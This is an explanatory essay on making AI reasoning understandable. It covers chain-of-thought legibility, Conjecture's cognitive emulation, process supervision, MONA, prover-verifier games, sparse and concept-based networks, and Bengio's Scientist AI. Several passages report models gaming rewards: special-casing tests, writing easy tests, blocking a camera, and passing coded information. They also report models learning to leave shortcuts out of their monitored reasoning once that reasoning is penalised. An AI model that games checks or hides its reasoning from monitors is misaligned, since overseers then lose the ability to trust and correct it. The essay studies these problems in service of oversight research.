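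Drift can happen even if the odd words are useless. The reward depends on the answer, so it is hard to isolate the tokens that contributed to it. If a meaningless word happens to appear in several successful attempts, training makes it more likely along with the other words in them. But a word might also acquire a new meaning that helps the model, as abbreviations do in someone's private notes. The difference matters for Leahy because useless words only make a causal trace harder to read, whereas useful ones leave part of the reasoning that a reader can't follow.

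In a 2025 study of 14 reasoning models, Arun Jose found that most of them, though not Claude, wrote partly unreadable reasoning and then a perfectly readable answer. Their reasoning got harder to read as the questions got harder. When he made a model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53 per cent, which suggests that the unreadable parts mattered, though some of the fall may have come from the gaps left by the deletions. However, when he sampled many attempts at the same question, the less readable ones were not right more often. Several researchers who regularly use these models doubt that their reasoning is usually as unreadable as Jose's measurements suggest.

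Later work at OpenAI partly separates the two explanations. The long runs of repeated words in o3's reasoning seem to have come mainly from a later stage of safety training. Even researchers who disagree about the rest think the repetition probably does nothing. Before that stage, the model's reasoning was less repetitive, but some of its terms had already changed meaning.

Making a model's reasoning more readable may slightly reduce its performance. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero using rewards, without first showing the model any worked solutions, and its reasoning mixed several languages. Adding a reward for keeping to one language made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

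*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes an attempt to get a small model to reason well in unreadable text. The experimenter rewarded the model both for right answers to mathematics problems and for unreadable reasoning, over as many as 4 million attempts and roughly a billion tokens. Even the longest unreadable runs never came close to the performance of very short readable ones. The model had learned from human text and had to invent a replacement for it. A larger model with much more training might manage this, but on this evidence a model doesn't easily find a private language that works better than English.

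### Why penalising the text can backfire

A developer who sees a model write "I'll just make the tests pass" might want to penalise such statements. Suppose a programming task gives a reward of 1 for passing its tests, and the model can always pass by writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected results. An honest attempt passes 40 per cent of the time, so it earns 0.4 on average. The developer subtracts 0.8 whenever the reasoning mentions the shortcut.

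| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and writes about it | 0.2 |
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut without writing about it | 1.0 |

As the developer intended, the penalty makes an honest solution earn more reward than a shortcut the model mentions in its written steps. But a shortcut it doesn't mention still earns the most. If the model needed to plan the shortcut in writing, the penalty might discourage the shortcut itself. If it didn't, training can change the text more easily than the shortcut.

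Google found this pattern in a small training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty on shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

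The shortcuts became more common, with signs of them in the model's solutions rising by 26 per cent. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model left unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61 per cent drop in vocabulary therefore greatly overstates the fall in mentioned shortcuts. The model probably wrote about them more briefly or in milder words.

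Google also did a comparable run in which the reward no longer depended on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

Other companies have made similar mistakes with less obvious results. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the reward could depend on the written reasoning in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, mostly in office tasks and computer use. One reader argued that this should have done no harm, because the reward in such tasks depends on whether the model completes them. Others replied that a second model is likely to mark down a stated plan to cheat if it judges the work and can see the reasoning. The post suggests that the training mostly affected what the models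 tended to write when they didn't need to write out their reasoning, and did little to improve their ability to reason without text.

OpenAI found that it had also accidentally graded written reasoning while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant. It saw no clear drop in how much the reasoning revealed about the models' behaviour, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern. The affected graders gave similar scores with and without the reasoning, and the reasoning stayed about as informative during training, according to a general measure.

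Redwood explained how a serious effect could still have escaped notice. OpenAI had used the affected grader in 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes. If the model had mentioned a troubling aim in one in 1,000 of those, the grader would have penalised only 15 episodes in every million. That is too few to change an average, but there was so much training that the model might still have learned not to mention such aims. Redwood had no evidence that this had happened and thought it unlikely. It also pointed out that developers can change the reasoning without grading it, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. Rewarding polite answers, for example, may make the reasoning more polite too.

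### People's reports of their own reasons

People are also unreliable at explaining why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when they asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

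Nisbett and Wilson also discussed a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier that closely resembles the hint test. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he walked past and set one cord swinging, as if by accident. Many people then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, usually within a minute. Fewer than a third of them reported that the moving cord had given them the idea. One of them, a psychology professor, instead described an image of monkeys swinging through trees.

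Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by thinking of plausible causes, much as an outside observer would. Claude did something similar when it added 36 and 59 one way and then described the schoolbook method instead. Both kinds of explanation draw on general knowledge of how such things usually happen, so they are right whenever things did happen in the usual way.

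Critics thought this conclusion too broad. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts fairly accurately if they speak while working on a problem and say only what they are attending to. They are much less accurate when asked afterwards why they did something. A chain of thought is more like speaking while working, which is a reason to expect it to be more accurate than the explanations Leahy complained about. But people who think aloud still don't report what they never noticed. Maier's professor, for example, might have honestly described the monkeys as they came to mind and still left out the cord.

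### A true history or a good argument

Requiring a causal trace from an AI may seem too strict if people can do science without knowing the true causes of their own ideas. Philosophers distinguish between having a good reason for a belief and holding the belief because of that reason. In 1971, Keith Lehrer imagined a lawyer who believes his client is innocent because tarot cards told him so. The lawyer then finds a complicated but sound argument from the evidence that the client is innocent. A court can accept that argument regardless of why the lawyer believes its conclusion.

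When people can check the whole argument for an AI's answer, they don't need to know how the model found it. A mathematician can follow a proof without that knowledge, for example. A chain of thought can therefore be an excellent justification for an answer even if it reveals nothing about how the model reached it. One could test the justification by giving the text to someone else and seeing whether it leads them to the same conclusion.

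However, the argument has to include everything that matters. Ought's judges accepted false claims about film reviews because they didn't notice that evidence was missing. An AI that favours one conclusion for an unstated reason could select true facts that support it, and a reader would find nothing wrong with any of the steps. A proof checker would reject a mathematical proof with a missing premise, but in medicine or policy there is nearly always more evidence than anyone can list. Whether a reader should believe the conclusion therefore depends partly on how and why the writer chose the evidence.

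The causes also matter for predicting what a system will do next. Lehrer's lawyer will believe the cards next time whether or not the evidence agrees, so a new client should care about the cards. Similarly, a model that switched to an answer because of a professor's opinion may follow the professor again, writing a sound argument if the professor is right and a plausible but flawed one if not.

Leahy wanted to limit what a system could do. His conclusion is about how the system works, so it depends on the written steps being the ones that produced the answer. A good argument for each answer would let people check the results, much as scientists check one another's, but it would not be enough for Leahy's purpose. The system might have reached those results by inferences that nobody could follow, and it could use the same inferences on tasks where nobody had asked for an argument.

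## Ways to build AI from understandable steps, and what they cost

Developers can write the reasoning steps as a program, so that the steps people read are the steps that run. Conjecture planned to build cognitive emulation this way. In the design it published in July 2023, engineers would break a human workflow into explicit stages and use ordinary code or a model trained only for that stage to carry out each one. They would keep the finished pieces in a library, and a person would supervise the system that built new ones.

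A shop might use such a system to handle complaints. One small model classifies the complaint, ordinary code looks up the order and applies the refund policy, and another model drafts a reply. Anyone can follow the steps from complaint to refund and check that the policy is right. But the classification step is still opaque, because nobody can say why the model labelled a complaint "damaged in transit".

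On the company's second anniversary, Leahy (2024) wrote in *Conjecture* that the company was "all in" on cognitive emulation and was already working with its first business customers. Its engineers divided tasks into basic building blocks and used fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), artificially generated data and surrounding software to get a language model to perform each one. Leahy wrote that the resulting systems did this "with perfect accuracy" and that a system that could do a task once could do it any number of times, but he gave no test results.

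Ordinary code behaves the same way each time it gets the same input. A stage that calls a language model keeps getting new inputs, and a classifier that has labelled 1,000 complaints correctly may still get the next one wrong. Leahy accepted that a cognitive emulation might write worse poetry than GPT-4 if it could do ten simple tasks in order without straying from them. Most shops would accept that tradeoff, but it is less attractive for scientific research, where choosing what to try next may have more in common with writing poetry than with working through a list of simple tasks.

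Conjecture's *Our Story* compares language models to engines and the company's systems to aeroplanes. It says the Wright brothers succeeded because they first built a glider they could control and treated the engine as the easier problem. The comparison fits the refund policy, which limits what the models can do. But unlike an engine, which only supplies power, a language model inside a workflow also makes some of the decisions.

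### Skills stored as readable code

A fixed workflow can do only what its builders thought of, so a general system also needs a way to learn. Conjecture's model for this was Voyager, a program that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023 to play the video game Minecraft. Voyager uses GPT-4 in a loop:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the character's surroundings and possessions, such as mining coal.
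2. GPT-4 writes a short JavaScript program to do it, reusing relevant programs from Voyager's library.
3. The game runs the program and returns the results and any errors, and GPT-4 revises the code.
4. When another call to GPT-4 judges the task complete, Voyager saves the program in the library as a new skill.

In 160 rounds, Voyager collected 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as earlier methods. GPT-4's weights stayed the same, so everything Voyager learned was in files that a programmer could read, test or delete. Voyager then used the same files in a new Minecraft world to complete tasks that rival programs could not.

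Readers of the library can see what each skill does but not how GPT-4 came up with it. When the researchers had the weaker GPT-3.5 write the code instead, Voyager found less than a fifth as many items. Voyager's ability therefore depended heavily on GPT-4's opaque reasoning, even though its knowledge was stored as readable code.

The library also became less tidy as it grew. Conjecture's *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, the December 2024 roadmap by Leahy and Alfour, praises early skills such as craftChest and mineCoalOre but criticises later ones such as catchFiveFishSafely and mineFiveCoalOresV2. A careful programmer would have written one skill for mining any number of any ore. XCON's engineers had the same trouble with their rules about computer parts and needed a rewrite to fix it.

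### The five-phase roadmap and the end of the company

Conjecture wanted to keep Voyager's readable skills and add the discipline that good programmers use to manage large projects. The roadmap had five phases, which the company expected to overlap.

| Phase | Aim | State in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | Make it easy to write and run programs that call language models | Tactics, an online platform open for testing |
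| 2. Language design | Create a programming language for such programs | CTAC, an early proof of concept |
| 3. Horizontal scaling | Combine many simple programs without losing track of them | Some debugging tools for internal use |
| 4. Vertical scaling | Teach a model harder skills while tracking what it learns | Internal fine-tuning research |
| 5. Cognitive emulation | Write programs that solve problems the way people do | Some early work, but no finished system |

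A Tactics program could be a single line, like the roadmap's example, which prompts a language model to "give me a random fluffy mammal" and stores the answer under a name. A reader can see the exact prompt and what the program did with the reply, but not why the model returned a chinchilla rather than a rabbit.

CTAC was inspired by Ltac, a language for directing the proof checker Coq. Ltac has a command that tries a method of proof and restores the earlier state if the method fails. Conjecture was considering similar commands for language models. One would have a model review a record of its recent steps, and another would turn such a record into a reusable program, much as Voyager saves a skill. People could inspect these programs before running them, pause them, or read the record afterwards.

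Some abilities do not fit well into code. Conjecture's examples were tasks that have to be quick, writing styles that would be painful to spell out, and facts that a model needs for many different jobs. For these, the company wanted "deliberate teaching", in which engineers would add one piece of knowledge to a model, check how the model generalised from it, and undo the change if the result was wrong. For example, a model that learned from computer programs should not also learn human psychology from the programmers' comments.

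It is difficult to teach an existing language model deliberately because nobody knows everything it already contains. Conjecture therefore imagined an "empty language model", trained on patterns but not facts, to which engineers could add the facts they wanted. The company could not afford to build one, so it experimented with fine-tuning instead. It called this research highly speculative but reported significant progress. Even an empty model would be partly opaque, because training would still set the weights that hold its patterns.

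Conjecture changed its product in 2025. *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, an online summary of his public remarks, attributes the change to funding constraints and commercial competition. In March 2026, Leahy announced that the company was closing. He became US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence.

Conjecture's published accounts of cognitive emulation describe a platform, an early programming language and a plan, but do not compare any system with an ordinary language model. The closure is evidence that the work was hard to fund, but only weak evidence about whether the approach could have succeeded, because nobody outside the company saw it tested.

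### Rewarding correct steps

Other researchers let training produce the reasoning but change what it rewards. Outcome supervision rewards a right answer however the model reached it, while process supervision rewards each correct step. Under process supervision, a solution that reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out loses credit for both steps.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared training on feedback about each reasoning step with training on feedback about only the final answer. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to mathematics problems. The researchers used these labels to train a second model to estimate the probability that each step was correct. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. If three steps had probabilities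 of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60, the solution would score 0.58, and a reader would know to check the third step first.

For each of 500 test problems, the researchers generated 1,860 solutions and chose one. The model that scored steps chose a correct answer for 78.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model trained on final answers and 69.6 per cent for taking the most common answer. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison is imperfect, but scoring steps also did better in a smaller experiment that removed this difference. The main drawback of scoring steps was the labour needed to label them.

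In an earlier study of easier problems, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2022 that rewarding outcomes alone produced about as many right answers as rewarding steps. But their best methods, which used feedback on steps or a model that imitated such feedback, reduced the share of right answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4 per cent, from a previous best of 14.0 per cent.

DeepSeek had less success with step rewards in large-scale training. It reported in 2025 that steps in general reasoning were hard to define, that checking them automatically was difficult, and that models could easily exploit the automatic judge. It instead trained R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers and a simple output format, and the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. A developer who can get such gains by rewarding outcomes alone has little commercial reason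 to pay for step labels.

Process supervision makes the written steps easier to trust as mathematics, but those steps don't necessarily show what caused the model's answer. Lightman and colleagues used scores for the steps to choose among finished solutions, which left the model that wrote them unchanged. If a developer uses the scores as rewards, the model may also learn to write steps that score well while doing other computation inside its forward passes.

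### Approving each action before seeing the result

A model that acts over many steps can learn a plan that its supervisors do not understand, even if each action looks harmless. In January 2025, Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced MONA ("myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval") to prevent this.

Reinforcement learning usually credits an action with the rewards that follow it. If r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number up to 1 that gives later rewards less weight, training favours the actions that lead to the largest value of

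r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

MONA replaces everything after the first term with an overseer's approval, A, of the action a_t in the situation s_t:

r_t + A(s_t, a_t)

The overseer can approve an action because she expects it to be useful later, so the model can still learn to plan ahead. But the model gets no credit for later successes she did not foresee. She has to judge the action before seeing its results, since approving actions because they had worked would bring back the incentive that MONA removes.

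In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write very simple tests that even a poor program could pass, because this made the later reward easier to earn. MONA relied on the overseer's approval to keep the tests good, and the model did not learn to write overly easy ones.

Another experiment used a simple grid in which an agent earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the run when it detected one going in. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push several others into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in only one box, as the designers wanted, and earned less reward.

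The researchers also tested a language model that handled loan applications and could gain by passing on coded information about applicants. Ordinary training encouraged this, while MONA did not.

MONA requires that the overseer be able to see why each action in a plan is worth taking, but not that anyone understand the computation within the action. If one action is writing a whole program, the model may use any number of opaque inferences to write it. Developers can reduce the opaque reasoning within each action by making the actions shorter, but the overseer then has more of them to judge.

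The model loses some capability because it will not learn a strategy that works for reasons the overseer cannot foresee, even if it repeatedly finds that strategy during training. This restriction was intended in the camera experiment, but in a search for new drugs it might rule out the best idea.

### Training a model to convince a weaker checker

Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to write solutions that people could check. In a 2024 study, they used a prover-verifier game, which other researchers had proposed three years earlier. A large language model, the prover, solved school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged its solutions. Training repeated the following steps:

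1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write right solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains again on solutions from both provers.

Without the sneaky prover, the helpful prover could get the verifier to accept its answers by using a confident tone, and nothing in training would teach the verifier that tone is poor evidence.

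Kirchner and colleagues also had people judge the solutions under a time limit. People made nearly twice as many mistakes judging solutions from a prover trained only to get right answers as they did judging solutions from a less heavily trained one. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately after it had been trained in the game, even though that training used a small model as the checker and no human judgements.

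A round of training for checkable solutions improved accuracy about half as much as training for correctness alone, but kept the solutions nearly as easy to check as before. The researchers called this difference in accuracy a "legibility tax". They suggested that using one model to find the answer and another to turn it into a readable solution might reduce the tax.

That suggestion would help a reader who wants a good argument, but the readable solution would not be a record of the steps that produced the answer, because the first model could have used inferences nobody could follow.

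### Networks made readable by design

Developers can also constrain the network itself, as OpenAI did with its weight-sparse transformers. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Leo Gao and colleagues trained such models on Python code and isolated the parts needed for simple tasks. These parts were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

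One task was to close quoted text in Python, which can open with a single or double quotation mark but must close with the same kind. The researchers found that one neuron in an early layer detected that a quotation mark was present, and another detected which kind it was. A later layer used the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the output. This procedure still worked after other parts of the network were removed, and a programmer might have written a similar one by hand.

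The researchers could only partly explain more complicated behaviour, such as keeping track of what kind of data a variable contained.

Gao and colleagues estimated that their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. This is partly because today's AI chips are designed to multiply full tables of numbers, and run little faster when many of those numbers are zeros scattered through the table. Gao told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that the best of the sparse models was perhaps as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, and hoped for a readable model at the level of GPT-3 within a few years.

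Other designs make the network reach its answer through concepts that people can name. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested this with photographs of 200 bird species. Their network first estimated 112 features, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then used only those estimates to choose a species. If it mistook a black wing for a brown one, a person could correct that feature and see whether the answer changed.

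| How the researchers trained the network | Species identified wrongly |
|---|---|
| Directly from photograph to species | 17.5% |
| Features and species together | 19.9% |
| Features first, then species from the features | About 24% |

Training everything together lowered accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points, but it made the features less trustworthy. A network can use small differences in a feature's score to pass on information unrelated to the feature's name. For example, a score of 0.81 for "black wing" might also encode something about the bird's surroundings. Training the features separately stops rewarding this, but it lowers accuracy more. In either case, people can follow the step from features to species but not the step from the photograph to the features.

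Modelling language takes far more than 112 concepts. In 2023, John Hewitt and colleagues introduced the Backpack language model, which gives each word several lists of numbers that often correspond to its different senses or uses. To predict the next word, the model multiplies each list by a weight and adds the results. People can read and edit a word's contribution, but a conventional transformer computes the weights in a way nobody can read. To predict text as well as an ordinary model with 124 million parameters, a Backpack needed 170 million, about 37 per cent more.

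In 2026 Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. It represents text using about 33,000 concepts that people have named and roughly 100,000 more that it found during training. A developer can strengthen or weaken a concept's influence on the output and see which concepts contributed to a given word. According to Guide Labs, the model performed in the same range as ordinary models trained on two to seven times as much text.

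Steerling-8B performs much better than the sparse transformers, but its explanations are less detailed. If the concepts "contract law" and "warning" raised the probability of a word, a reader knows what the model was representing when it produced that word, but not why the contract led it to produce a warning. The concepts the model found on its own also need names before they can be part of an understandable step, and some may not have good ones.

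### Bengio's Scientist AI

In February 2025, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and his co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero that year to develop it. While Leahy wanted an AI that works the way people coordinate in science, Bengio drew on the scientific habit of considering several theories at once.

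A Scientist AI has two main parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Ideally, the answer y to a question x takes account of every theory T, weighted by how probable it is given the data D:

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(y | x, T)

Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug will harm a patient. One theory has a probability of 90 per cent and predicts a 1 per cent chance of harm. Another has a probability of 10 per cent and predicts a 50 per cent chance. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9 per cent. The doctor can see that most of the risk comes from the second theory and decide whether to run a test that would rule it out.

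People could understand the theories, provided they can read them. The inference machine would be a neural network, because nobody can list every theory and add up the results. Its estimates would therefore be opaque. A theory that predicts well may be too complicated for people to follow. In that case, limiting the system to short, readable theories would make its predictions worse.

Bengio and colleagues hoped to use such a system as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the chance of harm is too high. In a 2024 paper, they proved upper bounds on the true risk by taking the highest estimate from any theory that remains reasonably plausible. In the drug example, the highest estimate is 50 per cent and the average is 5.9 per cent, so a guardrail with a 10 per cent limit would block the drug if it used the highest estimate but allow it if it used the average. The proof assumes that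 the correct theory is among those the system considers. The researchers tested their rules in a small simulation in which an agent had to avoid choices that could cause an explosion.

Early experiments on the inference machine were also modest. In 2023, Edward Hu, Bengio and colleagues trained language models to produce many different lines of reasoning in proportion to how well each explained the answer, rather than only the one that earned the highest reward. With 50 worked examples, this method did much better on simple arithmetic than ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The result shows that models can be trained to produce a range of explanations, but explaining sums is much simpler than weighing theories about biology.

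A Scientist AI would also be unable to pursue a goal by itself. A user could ask it which experiment would best separate two theories, then run the experiment and give it the results. This would be slower than giving the whole project to an AI agent, especially if the project needed thousands of quick decisions.

### When the hard thinking stays inside a model call

A readable workflow may contain very little of the reasoning that matters. Suppose a program for scientific research reads the literature, forms a hypothesis, designs an experiment and writes up the result. Anyone can follow the order of these steps, but the program forms the hypothesis by calling a language model, and the workflow doesn't show how the model does it. Voyager had this problem on a smaller scale, since its results fell sharply when a weaker model wrote the skills.

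Builders can divide a difficult stage into smaller steps. The system might first list five unexplained observations, then propose possible causes of each, then make a prediction that would distinguish between those causes. A person could reject a cause that contradicts a known fact before the system continues. The million-step Towers of Hanoi run used extremely small steps, but people had already supplied the method. When nobody knows the method, builders may reach a stage that they cannot divide and can only check its result.

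Smaller models are also a partial solution. A model trained only to label complaints is less able to do unexpected work than a general model, and developers can test it on the full range of complaints they expect. But a stage that needs broad judgement will probably need a general model. General models have also become better at solving problems without writing out the steps, so a stage that looks small in the program may do work that would take a person half an hour.

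Developers can test how much of a system's ability comes from its opaque parts by replacing the main model with a weaker one while keeping the workflow, as Voyager's researchers did, and separately by removing the workflow while keeping the model. If only the first change greatly reduces performance, the readable workflow organises the work but contributes little of the ability. Conjecture never published such a comparison for cognitive emulation.

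### Competition, and the difference between a delay and a ceiling

Developers who do not require understandable steps can use every method available to those who do, plus others. They should therefore be ahead unless the requirement itself improves performance, as scoring steps did for Lightman and colleagues. Sutton's bitter lesson is another reason to expect them to be ahead, because hand-designed structure often makes it harder to benefit from more computation.

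How far AI built from understandable steps lags behind other AI depends on whether this constraint makes it less efficient or limits what it can do. A less efficient system can still reach the same ability with more time, labour or computation, but no amount of these will overcome a limit while the constraint remains. Some of these approaches have both problems.

| Approach | What more resources could make up for | What they could not make up for |
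|---|---|---|
| Explicit workflow | Engineering time and extra model calls | Skills nobody can write down, unless a model supplies them |
| Rewards for steps | The labour of labelling | Good steps that the graders wrongly reject |
| MONA | The overseer's time | Plans whose value the overseer cannot foresee |
| Prover-verifier game | Longer solutions and more training | Right solutions that the verifier cannot follow |
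| Weight-sparse network | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | No ceiling shown so far |
| Named concepts only | A longer list of concepts | Distinctions that people have not named |
| Scientist AI | Computation for comparing theories | Speed and independence in pursuing goals |

If prices keep falling, lower efficiency amounts to a delay. For example, if the cost of a given ability falls tenfold a year, a system that needs 1,000 times the computation can reach it for the same money three years later. This assumes that cheaper computing and better methods help both kinds of system equally. The developer of the less efficient system would also stay permanently three years behind, which may be too long in a race but would matter little otherwise.

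Ceilings are harder to deal with, but they can rise. In 2016, AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that commentators at first suspected was a mistake. An overseer using MONA might have refused to approve it. Professional players later studied the move and came to understand it, so the same overseer might approve a similar one today. But a person or an AI system had to play it first, and a company whose systems all followed MONA would have to rely on people or other companies' systems for such discoveries.

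Conjecture's answer was partly commercial. Leahy argued that businesses want software that carries out instructions reliably, not "a quirky brain in a jar with a personality disorder". That is a good reason to expect a market for readable systems in areas such as refunds, where errors have to be explained and the work doesn't require exceptional ability. But customers might still choose an opaque system for research or programming if it did much more of the work. Conjecture's own difficulties in the market are weak evidence against Leahy's argument, though a company of about 20 people might have struggled with any product.

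Its other answer was political. In the roadmap, Conjecture assumed that people would make "the sensible choice" not to build superintelligence directly, and referred readers to a policy proposal to achieve this. A law could require a causal trace for certain uses, or ban training some opaque systems. The delay would then matter much less because rivals would have to accept it too. But the plan would then depend on a political agreement that better engineering cannot produce, which may help explain why Leahy moved from building AI to campaigning about it.

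Developers could also use an understandable system for only part of the work. A bank might let an opaque model look for signs of fraud but require an understandable system to decide whether to freeze an account. The understandable system would have to be good enough to judge the evidence, but not to find it. This works when checking is much easier than discovery, so it would not help with a proposal that is very hard to follow, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

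### How easily an owner could remove the constraint

Leahy conceded in a 2023 interview that making a cognitive emulation superhumanly intelligent would probably be straightforward. Its owner could do it by changing some settings, and the argument for its safety would then no longer hold. A competitor could also copy the useful parts of the design without the limits.

Conjecture did not claim to have solved this, but said its approach would shift the danger from misalignment, where a system does something its owner did not intend, to misuse, where the owner chooses to do something dangerous. That would be an improvement for a careful owner, who could avoid an accident by following the instructions. With an opaque system, even a careful owner might not know which instructions to follow. The benefit also depends on who has access, and people outside the company would have no easy way to check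 whether a private system still had its limits.

How hard a constraint is to remove depends on where it is. Anyone who controls a workflow can skip it and call the language model directly, so Conjecture's form of readability is among the easiest to remove. The owner of a model trained using MONA would need to train it further with ordinary rewards, which takes more skill and computation than skipping a workflow but much less than training a new model. A weight-sparse network is harder to convert, because letting its zero weights change would make room for new connections but wouldn't give them useful values. Its owner would probably do better to start with an ordinary network.

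Although Scientist AI only answers questions, a user and the system could together act like an agent without any change to the model. The user could ask which action would be most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, report what happened and ask again. Bengio and colleagues recognised this danger and proposed a guardrail in which the system assesses the risk of such requests before answering them. A short program could automate the loop unless the developer controlled access to the model and made sure that every answer passed through the guardrail.
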